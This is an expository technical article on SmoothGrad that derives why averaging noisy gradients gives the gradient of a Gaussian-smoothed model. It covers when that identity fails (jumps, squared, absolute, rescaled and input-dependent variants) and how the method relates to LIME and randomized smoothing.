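# SmoothGrad as the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model, and its link to randomized smoothing

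## Gradient attributions, SmoothGrad and Gaussian smoothing

Five researchers at Google introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 as a method for explaining the output of a trained neural network. The user picks one input, typically an image, makes many copies with random Gaussian noise added, computes the network's gradient at each copy and averages the gradients. The result is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it matters to the output. For images, the scores form a heatmap called an attribution map or saliency map. As the number of noisy copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of the original network blurred by a Gaussian. This links SmoothGrad to other techniques that query a model at randomly altered inputs, including the explanation method LIME and a defence called randomized smoothing.

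### From a class score to a saliency map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most networks then turn the scores into probabilities with softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the scores before softmax, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. The base model is the function $f$ from images to single numbers that we get by fixing the class.

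The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of the $d$ partial derivatives of $f$, one per pixel value. It gives the best linear approximation to the model near $x$:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta \quad\text{for small }\delta.$$

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, for which the approximation is exact. If $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the size of $w_i$ is a natural measure of how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, so they replaced $w$ with the gradient at the given image. To display the gradient as an image, they took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, the same procedure used in training.

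They also had some evidence that the maps locate objects. They used the maps and a colour-based segmentation step to draw bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, and reached a 46.4% error rate with a network that had never been trained on object locations. The winner, which had been, reached 29.9%.

A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which is narrower than importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a near-zero gradient if the score has levelled off around the input.

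### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat et al., 2017) shows a raw gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle. The bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many of the rest look random to a human eye.

One cause is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$ that many networks apply between their layers. Its slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a chain of linear maps and is therefore affine, meaning linear up to a constant. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the input space of a ReLU network therefore splits into linear regions, on each of which the network is an affine function. The gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines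 the borders as the points where the gradient is discontinuous. The output is continuous across a border, so a small step over it hardly changes the class score but can change every entry of the gradient.

The number of creases can be very large. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) derives a lower bound under which an extra hidden layer twice as wide as the $d$-dimensional input multiplies the attainable number of regions by $2^d$. This bound applies to the weights that give the most regions, and a trained network may have far fewer. A count of regions also doesn't show that neighbouring regions have very different slopes.

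In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled Brownian motion, so nearby points had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. They proved that in fully connected networks, the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as $2^{-L}$ in the number of layers $L$. Skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), combined with batch normalisation, slow the decay to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. These results are for networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect.

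For trained networks, the best evidence comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks with identical architectures and settings, varying only how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), a sharper bend gave gradient maps with more fine-grained detail, on average over ten random seeds. So the ReLU accounts for part of the graininess. It can't be the only cause, since many current networks use smooth activations whose gradients never jump but may still change quickly. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, attribute the graininess to training more generally, because the usual objectives reward correct outputs and place no constraint on input gradients.

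### The 2017 recipe and its evidence

Smilkov and colleagues illustrated the problem by plotting the gradient at one pixel as they moved an image in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ was a single draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. A person cannot tell the first and last images apart, and the model classified every image along the path correctly. Yet the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely. The plot shows these derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient, so the variation was not negligible.

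From this they argued that the gradient at any single point means less than a local average of gradients, and they proposed smoothing the derivative with a Gaussian kernel. The exact average is an integral over the whole space of images, which nobody can compute, so they estimated it by sampling:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

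The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. The SmoothGrad paper recommends 10% to 20% of the gap between the largest and smallest pixel values, but notes that the ideal level depends on the image. It also recommends about 50 noisy copies and reports little further change beyond that. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes, while the raw gradient takes one.

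Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad by eye. They inspected a random sample of 200 images, using an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, and judged the maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the input. The improvement was largest where the object stood against a uniform background. They acknowledged that a cleaner map may not be more accurate, since they had no ground truth to compare with and perhaps pixels scattered across the image really are central to the network's decision. They called their explanation of the noise a conjecture, and their one plot of a single pixel could hardly settle it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies, still leaves open whether the speckle encodes real features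 of the model.

Fifty copies may also be too few. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods react to their settings, compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps hardly changed for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but changed considerably more for ordinary networks. This is consistent with sampling error, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so going from 50 copies to 800 takes sixteen times as much computation and cuts the error to a quarter. The same study found that the maps are also highly sensitive to $\sigma$, and adding copies does not reduce that sensitivity.

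### Gaussian convolution as a local average

To convolve a function with a Gaussian is to replace its value at each point by a weighted average of the values around that point, with weights that follow a bell curve. In one dimension, picture the graph of $f$ as a jagged mountain profile and slide a bell-shaped window along it. At each position the window returns one average height, and the averages trace out a rounder profile. As a formula,

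$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(x+u)\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,du=\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

About 68% of the weight lies within $\sigma$ of $x$ and about 95% within $2\sigma$. The same form applies to images, with independent noise on every pixel value. In that case, $f_\sigma$ is the smoothed model.

The function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.1, but the derivative, $1+10\cos(100x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Its value at a single point therefore mostly reflects the ripple and gives almost no information about the line's slope. Convolving a wave $\sin(kx)$ with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies its height by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.05$, the ripple shrinks by a factor of more than 200,000 and the derivative is almost exactly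 1. With $\sigma=0.01$, the ripple keeps 61% of its height, and the derivative still swings between about −5 and 7.

The example also shows why $\sigma$ matters so much. Taking a derivative multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ by $k$, which favours fine detail, while the Gaussian suppresses fine detail. The product $k\,e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$ peaks at $k=1/\sigma$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the combination as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle band of frequencies. Changing $\sigma$ moves this band, so two noise levels can give different maps for the same network and image without either being a mistake.

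In one dimension, most noisy copies land close to $x$, but in $d$ dimensions, when $d$ is large, almost all of them land at a distance very near $\sigma\sqrt d$. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 values, about 268,000, so this distance is about $518\sigma$. At 10% noise, that is a tenth of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The average is "local" only in that each pixel moves a little.

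Averaging pixel by pixel also assumes that the noise changes the scores without moving the high-scoring areas, so that the changes cancel out. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found that noise in a neural weather-forecasting model shifted these areas sideways by a different amount for each copy, so the plain average smeared them out.

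### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Several different computations go by the name SmoothGrad. The formula above averages signed gradients, so a positive derivative at one noisy copy can cancel a negative one at another. Taking the absolute value of the finished average, for display, only discards the signs. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging gives a different quantity. Suppose that the derivative $g$ for some pixel is 3 at half of the noisy copies and −1 at the other half:

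| Variant | Formula | Score for this pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed SmoothGrad | $\mathbb E[g]$ | 1 |
| Absolute SmoothGrad | $\mathbb E[\lvert g\rvert]$ | 2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, squares averaged | $\mathbb E[g^2]$ | 5 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, average squared | $(\mathbb E[g])^2$ | 1 |
| VarGrad | $\operatorname{Var}(g)$ | 4 |

Sarpong and Commey note that only the signed average is the gradient of the smoothed model, although their survey defines SmoothGrad by the absolute form. The name SmoothGrad-Squared also refers to two different quantities. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) square each gradient and then average in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, while *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) averages the gradients first and then squares the result.

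Hooker and colleagues replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a constant, retrained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Across three image datasets, signed SmoothGrad did worse than a single raw gradient, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both the raw gradient and a random ranking. They used 15 noisy copies, far fewer than 50, which may have hurt the signed average. But since $\mathbb E[g^2]=(\mathbb E[g])^2+\operatorname{Var}(g)$, both successful variants include the variance of the gradient, which the gradient of the smoothed model does not, so their success is not evidence for the signed average.

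Practitioners may not know which variant they are running. Hooker and colleagues reported that the code released with SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default. The library from PAIR, a Google research group, defaults to 15% noise and 25 copies, with the squaring option, called "magnitude", switched on. MONAI, a medical-imaging library, has the same defaults.

### LIME and randomized smoothing

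Perturbation methods explain a prediction without gradients by altering the input and recording how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known of these methods. LIME greys out random patches of an image, collects the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

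Randomized smoothing predicts the class that a base classifier picks most often over Gaussian-noised copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this prediction stays the same under every perturbation shorter than a certain radius, which grows with the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ and with the top class's lead over the other classes.

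Smilkov and colleagues had to judge SmoothGrad by eye. If its average is the gradient of $f_\sigma$, we can ask more precise questions. Under what conditions does the equality hold? Can someone who sees only a model's outputs recover the same map? How far can the map change when the input moves by a given distance, and does that limit hold against an attacker who tries to change the explanation without changing the prediction? Since nobody deploys $f_\sigma$, how much can we learn about $f$ from the gradient of $f_\sigma$?

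## Why averaging noisy gradients gives the gradient of a smoothed model

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the base model $f$ at noisy copies of the input, whereas the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ averages the outputs of $f$ at such copies. For most neural networks we can differentiate and average in either order and get the same result:

$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]=\nabla\,\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)]=\nabla f_\sigma(x),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

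When the equality holds, it is exact at every noise level $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ gives the gradient of a blurrier model, and averaging finitely many noisy copies adds sampling error, but neither introduces a bias. The equality fails for some functions, and several popular variants of SmoothGrad don't compute the smoothed model's gradient.

### Moving the derivative inside the average

Let $\varphi_\sigma$ be the density of the noise and $e_i$ the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. To find the slope of $f_\sigma$ for pixel $i$, we raise that pixel by a small amount $h$ and divide the change in $f_\sigma$ by $h$:

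$$\frac{f_\sigma(x+he_i)-f_\sigma(x)}{h}=\int\frac{f(x+u+he_i)-f(x+u)}{h}\,\varphi_\sigma(u)\,du.$$

The noise has the same distribution at both inputs, so the two terms combine into one integral. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the fraction inside the integral approaches $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $x+u$. If the integral also approaches the integral of that derivative, the identity follows.

It does so whenever $f$ is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant $L$ satisfies $|f(a)-f(b)|\le L\|a-b\|$ for all inputs $a$ and $b$. The fraction then never exceeds $L$ in size, so the dominated convergence theorem lets us swap the limit and the integral. By Rademacher's theorem, the points where a Lipschitz function has no gradient have zero total volume, so an input with Gaussian noise added lands on one with probability zero.

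ReLU networks meet this condition because each layer applies a linear map and then a function whose slope is at most 1, which makes the whole network Lipschitz. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that the same holds for internal neurons and softmax probabilities. They credit the proof of the SmoothGrad identity to earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Software has to pick a value for the derivative at the kink of a ReLU, usually 0, but the choice doesn't affect the average.

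It is also enough for $f$ to be locally Lipschitz, with a constant that may grow away from the origin, as long as $f$ and its gradient don't grow faster than the Gaussian's tails decay. Polynomial growth is safe. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, apparently unintentionally, of noise whose tails are too heavy. The paper replaces the Gaussian with other noise distributions, which is legitimate because the argument above never used the Gaussian's shape. But one of them, which the paper labels the Poisson kernel, has density $1/(\pi(1+u^2))$, and under this noise the average of $\max(0,x+u)$ is infinite. The averaged gradient is still between 0 and 1, but it isn't the gradient of the average output, because that average isn't finite.

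Their framework also covers NoiseGrad, which multiplies the network's weights by random factors and averages the resulting input gradients. Since the gradient and the average can again be interchanged, NoiseGrad estimates the input gradient of a model averaged over random weights. This model differs from $f_\sigma$, which keeps the weights fixed and averages over noisy inputs.

### Stein's lemma

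A second derivation reaches $\nabla f_\sigma$ without differentiating $f$ at all. Substituting $z=x+u$ moves $x$ out of the network and into the density:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz.$$

Now only the Gaussian depends on $x$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$. Since $z-x$ is the noise, this gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)].$$

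If the output tends to be higher when the noise increases pixel $i$, the average of $\epsilon_i f(x+\epsilon)$ is positive, and so is the smoothed model's slope with respect to that pixel. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives the formula this way and requires only that $\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)^2]$ be finite. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), on reinforcement learning, uses the same formula to get a gradient from function values alone.

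To connect this formula with SmoothGrad, we integrate by parts. In one dimension,

$$\int f'(x+u)\,\varphi_\sigma(u)\,du=\Big[f(x+u)\,\varphi_\sigma(u)\Big]_{-\infty}^{\infty}-\int f(x+u)\,\varphi_\sigma'(u)\,du.$$

The bracket vanishes, because the Gaussian's tails shrink faster than $f$ grows. The derivative of the density is $\varphi_\sigma'(u)=-\frac{u}{\sigma^2}\varphi_\sigma(u)$, so the two minus signs cancel. Doing this for each pixel in turn gives Stein's lemma:

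$$\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)].$$

The two derivations need different assumptions. The right-hand side equals $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$ for any function of moderate growth, even a discontinuous one. The left-hand side equals it only if integration by parts is valid, which requires that we can recover $f$ along a line by integrating its derivative. Functions with this property are called weakly differentiable, and locally Lipschitz functions are the most familiar kind.

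### A kink and a jump

Take a single ReLU, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$. Let $\phi$ be the density of a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ the probability that such a variable falls below a given value. The smoothed function is

$$f_\sigma(x)=x\,\Phi(x/\sigma)+\sigma\,\phi(x/\sigma).$$

When we differentiate, the two terms that contain $\phi$ cancel because $\phi'(t)=-t\phi(t)$, leaving $\Phi(x/\sigma)$. SmoothGrad gives the same answer. The slope is 1 at each noisy copy above zero and 0 at the others, so the average slope is the probability that a noisy copy is above zero, $\Phi(x/\sigma)$.

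At $x=0.5$ with $\sigma=1$, the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is 0.69. Averaging over 50 noisy copies estimates the smoothed gradient with a standard error of about 0.07. At $x=-0.5$, the raw gradient is 0 and the smoothed gradient is 0.31. A unit switched off at the input still gets a positive score because some noisy copies switch it on.

If $f$ is a step function that is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, its smoothed version is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, whose gradient is $\phi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$. With $\sigma=1$, this gradient is 0.40 at the jump and 0.35 at $x=0.5$. But the slope of $f$ is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the gradient at every noisy copy is 0 and SmoothGrad gives 0 however many copies we use. The weighted average of outputs, $\mathbb E[\epsilon f(x+\epsilon)]/\sigma^2$, still gives the correct value. Integration by parts fails here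 because the slopes on either side of the jump contain no information about its height.

So it isn't enough for $f$ to have a derivative almost everywhere, even if $f$ is also continuous. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return 0 for it too.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use Stein's lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same large-sample limit, but they state the lemma with too weak a condition. Their Lemma 1 requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite average size. The step function meets both requirements, but the lemma and their main theorem, which is stated for an arbitrary function $f$, are both false for it. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which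 used small networks with ELU activations, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Torop and colleagues repeat this version of the lemma, but they apply it to ReLU networks, for which it holds.

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, require $f$ to be locally integrable and its gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. If "gradient" means the ordinary derivative wherever it exists, the step function also meets these conditions. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using the distributional gradient, a generalised derivative that represents a jump as an infinitely narrow spike whose area equals the jump's height. Averaging the spike over Gaussian noise gives exactly the missing $\phi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$. Backpropagation omits the spike because it computes ordinary derivatives.

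The distinction matters for any model with jumps. A decision tree is constant between its thresholds, so SmoothGrad assigns zero to every feature. It also does so when applied to a classifier's final decision (1 for the chosen class, 0 for the others) instead of its score. Averaging that decision over noisy copies of the input gives the vote share used in randomized smoothing. The vote share has a well-defined gradient, but averaging the gradients of the decisions does not give it.

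### The Hessian of a smoothed ReLU network

The same failure occurs with second derivatives, even for ordinary ReLU networks. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry for features $i$ and $j$ measures how the slope for feature $i$ changes with feature $j$. Torop and colleagues wanted to use these entries to measure interactions between features. But a ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and averaging Hessians over noisy copies of the input gives a matrix of zeros.

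The Hessian of $f_\sigma$ is usually not zero. For the single ReLU, the smoothed gradient is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$ and its slope is $\phi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$. This is also the gradient of the smoothed step function, because the derivative of a ReLU is a step.

Torop and colleagues solve the problem by applying the output form of Stein's lemma to the gradient. Each entry of $\nabla f$ now plays the part of $f$, which gives

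$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\epsilon\,\nabla f(x+\epsilon)^\top\big].$$

They proved this for every Lipschitz function. To estimate it, they draw $n$ noise vectors, compute one gradient for each, and average the products:

$$\hat H^\circ=\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\nabla f(x+\epsilon_i)^\top,\qquad \hat H=\tfrac12\big(\hat H^\circ+(\hat H^\circ)^\top\big).$$

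A Hessian is symmetric but a finite average of these products generally isn't, so the second step averages the matrix with its transpose. SmoothGrad already uses the gradients in these products, so one set of samples yields both the smoothed gradient and the smoothed Hessian. The extra computation comes from the products, each of which has $d^2$ entries, or about $10^{10}$ for ImageNet images. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy in the paper's bound also grows in proportion to $d$.

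In one test with a known answer, they trained a ReLU network to reproduce the function $Kx_1x_2$ on a square, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $K$, so a symmetric average around the origin should give $(5+3+12-10)/4=2.5$. The estimate was about 2.5 for all the noise variances they tried except the smallest, where irregularities in the trained network affected it.

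They also tested how well the derivatives predict the base model nearby. Starting from the true output $f(x)$, they extrapolated with either a gradient alone or a gradient and a Hessian, and measured the mean squared error over a ball around $x$. For the predicted class score of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the errors were:

| Derivatives used | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
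| Raw gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

The smoothed gradient's error was smaller than the raw gradient's by a factor of about ten or more at every radius. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Torop and colleagues chose $\sigma$ so that the noisy copies would lie roughly at the ball's radius or slightly inside it, whereas a raw gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$. But the errors are for $f$, not $f_\sigma$, so they show that the gradient of the smoothed model can carry accurate information about the original. Adding the Hessian did not help in every task. When the same derivatives were used to attack the classifier on CIFAR-10, adding the Hessian strengthened the attack for small perturbations, but at the largest size tested, it left accuracy at 4.5%, while SmoothGrad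 alone reduced it to 0%.

Because $f_\sigma$ has derivatives of every order, it can also replace $f$ in proofs that require a smooth model. Myana and colleagues did this in 2026 for a stability theorem that requires the gradient to change at a limited rate. ReLU networks violate this requirement at their kinks, so the team applied the theorem to $f_\sigma$ and cited the SmoothGrad identity to describe its gradient. They correctly call $f_\sigma$ an arbitrarily close surrogate, since the outputs of $f_\sigma$ and $f$ differ by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$ for a network with Lipschitz constant $L$. But the theorem concerns $f_\sigma$ rather than $f$, and the bound on how fast the gradient of $f_\sigma$ changes weakens as $\sigma$ shrinks. Their experiments used unsmoothed ReLU networks.

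### Frequencies and Taylor series

Another way to see the identity is to break the model into waves. Adding noise to the input of a wave gives

$$\mathbb E[\sin(k(x+\epsilon))]=\sin(kx)\,\mathbb E[\cos(k\epsilon)]+\cos(kx)\,\mathbb E[\sin(k\epsilon)].$$

The last average is zero because the noise is symmetric, and $\mathbb E[\cos(k\epsilon)]$ is the factor $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$ that shrank the ripple in the earlier example. Since this factor doesn't depend on $x$, we can differentiate before or after averaging and get the same result.

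Halving the frequency in the earlier example gives $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$, whose raw gradient ranges from −4 to 6. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.02$ narrows the range to about −2 to 4, and with $\sigma=0.1$ the gradient is almost exactly 1.

With $d$ inputs, a wave has a frequency vector $\omega$ with one entry per pixel, and Gaussian smoothing multiplies its height by $e^{-\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2/2}$. The length of $\omega$ increases with the number of pixels involved, so a wave with the same frequency $k$ in every pixel of an Inception v3 input has $\|\omega\|=k\sqrt d\approx518k$. Noise that barely affects a pattern in one pixel can therefore erase a pattern that depends on the sum of all of them. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that noise from any distribution with a density suppresses high frequencies, though the exact factor above is specific to Gaussian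 noise.

A Taylor series gives a different picture, which is accurate only for a smooth model and little noise. We expand the gradient at $x+\epsilon$ in powers of the noise and average. Odd powers vanish by symmetry, and the first surviving correction is

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\nabla f(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla(\Delta f)(x)+\cdots,$$

where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2f/\partial x_i^2$ over all pixels. SmoothGrad thus adds information about third derivatives to the raw gradient. As $\sigma$ goes to zero the correction disappears, in agreement with the convergence result in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*.

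*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) expands both SmoothGrad and VarGrad in this way. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient, and its leading term for pixel $i$ is $\sigma^2\sum_j(\partial^2f/\partial x_i\partial x_j)^2$, which does not contain the raw gradient.

The series can be very inaccurate outside its range. At $x=0$, the wavy function above has a raw gradient of 6. With $\sigma=0.02$, the first correction lowers this to 3.5, while the true smoothed gradient is 4.0. With $\sigma=0.1$, the first correction lowers it to −56.5, while the true value is 1. For a ReLU network, the series instead underestimates the effect of smoothing. All the higher derivatives are zero away from the kinks, so the series gives no change, although we saw the gradient of a single ReLU drop from 1 to 0.69.

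### Variants that break the identity

The identity works because averaging and differentiation are both linear. If we apply a nonlinear operation to each gradient before averaging, it generally fails.

Absolute values are a common case, and the result may not be a gradient. If a map $v$ is the gradient of a smooth function, then $\partial v_1/\partial x_2$ must equal $\partial v_2/\partial x_1$, because both are the same mixed second derivative. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, absolute SmoothGrad returns $v_1=\mathbb E|x_2+\epsilon_2|$ and $v_2=\mathbb E|x_1+\epsilon_1|$. At the point $(0,1)$ with $\sigma=1$, the two derivatives are 0.68 and 0, so this map is not the gradient of any function, including a smoothed model.

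Sarpong and Commey claim that absolute SmoothGrad is never the gradient of a smoothed model, because the average of absolute values differs from the absolute value of the average. That argument shows only that it is not the gradient of $f_\sigma$. With a single input feature, their claim is wrong, since integrating $|f'|$ gives another model whose smoothed version has absolute SmoothGrad as its gradient. With two or more interacting features, the example above supports their claim.

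A more practical drawback of squaring is that the average then includes the gradient's variance. For $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ and $\sigma=0.1$, signed SmoothGrad returns 1, the slope of the underlying line. Averaging squared gradients gives 13.5, of which 12.5 comes from the ripple. More noise doesn't remove this contribution, because the ripple's squared gradient is never negative and so can't cancel out.

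*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory explanations when the noise level changes. An example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.1\sin(50x_2)$ at a peak of the sine term, where the slope for $x_2$ is zero. With $\sigma=0.001$, the squared scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.06 for $x_2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, they are 1 and 12.5, which reverses the ranking. The signed scores at this point are 1 and 0 at both noise levels.

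VarGrad keeps only the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the input. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is the same at every copy, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, including features with large weights. Sarpong and Commey define VarGrad correctly as a variance, but then describe both it and SmoothGrad as estimators of the gradient of a smoothed model. The linear example shows that this description is wrong for VarGrad.

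Rescaling each map before averaging also breaks the identity. Suppose half of the noisy copies have gradient $(9,0)$ and the other half have gradient $(0,1)$. The average is $(4.5,0.5)$, so the first feature matters nine times as much as the second. If we first scale each map so that its largest entry is 1, the average becomes $(0.5,0.5)$ and the two features get equal scores. Rescaling the averaged map is harmless because it multiplies all the scores for that input by the same number.

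A method can also average something other than a gradient. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) explain vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, by treating each layer as a matrix that depends on the input. The derivative of such a layer has two parts, the matrix itself and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE discards the second term, which the team found to be unstable, and averages what remains over small rotations and Gaussian noise. The paper correctly shows that the Gaussian step is a convolution that suppresses high frequencies, but this is true of any quantity averaged over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad's average is also the gradient of a smoothed model, because the quantity it averages is itself a gradient.

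The difference appears in $f(x_1,x_2)=s(x_2)\,x_1$, where the second feature controls a gate $s$ on the first. If we treat the gate as a fixed weight, as DAVE does, the map is $(s(x_2),0)$. The second feature then receives no attribution however strongly it affects the output, even after averaging over noise.

### Noise that depends on the input

Mehrpanah and colleagues write many gradient explanations in the general form $\mathbb E[\nabla f(\tilde x)]$, where each method draws $\tilde x$ from its own distribution around $x$. SmoothGrad has this form, but the form alone does not guarantee that the averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed model. The derivation relies on $\tilde x$ being $x$ plus noise whose distribution does not depend on $x$. Adjusting the noise to keep pixel values within their limits can violate this condition.

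Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside their permitted range. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 noisy copies of each and noise of 20% of the pixel range. Every image had some out-of-range values, which made up 12.62% of all noisy pixel values. They think these values cause the speckle that remains even after many samples.

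Noisy pixels can be clipped to the permitted range. If we treat clipping as the network's first layer and differentiate through it, the average gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, but that model is a smoothed version of "clip, then apply $f$" rather than of $f$ alone. If we differentiate only with respect to the clipped image, this equality fails. For example, suppose $f(x)=x$ on the range from 0 to 1, and a white pixel has $x=1$. Half of the noisy copies exceed 1, so differentiating through the clipping gives an average slope of 0.5, which is the true slope of the average clipped output. Differentiating only with respect to the clipped pixel gives 1. Neither choice is ideal for an explanation, since the first halves a white pixel's score just because it is white.

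Zhou and colleagues propose a different fix, AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel $i$ its own noise level $\sigma_i$. Their recommended setting makes $\sigma_i$ about 0.45 times the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, which keeps at least 97.5% of the draws within the range. A mid-grey pixel gets the most noise, and a completely black or white pixel gets none.

For any one image, AdaptGrad still returns the gradient of a smoothed model, provided that we hold the noise levels fixed while differentiating. But another image has other noise levels, and therefore another smoothed model. The maps for different images are no longer gradients of one function. If we let the noise level vary with $x$, as it does in AdaptGrad, and write $s(x)$ for it and $Z$ for a standard normal variable, the chain rule gives

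$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb E[f(x+s(x)Z)]=\mathbb E\big[f'(x+s(x)Z)\,(1+s'(x)Z)\big].$$

AdaptGrad omits the part of the derivative that contains $s'(x)$. For $f(x)=x^2/2$ and a pixel darker than mid-grey, it returns $x$, while the full derivative is about $1.2x$. Ordinary SmoothGrad can have a similar problem if the software sets $\sigma$ to a percentage of each image's own range rather than of the range permitted for all images, because $\sigma$ then also changes from one image to the next.

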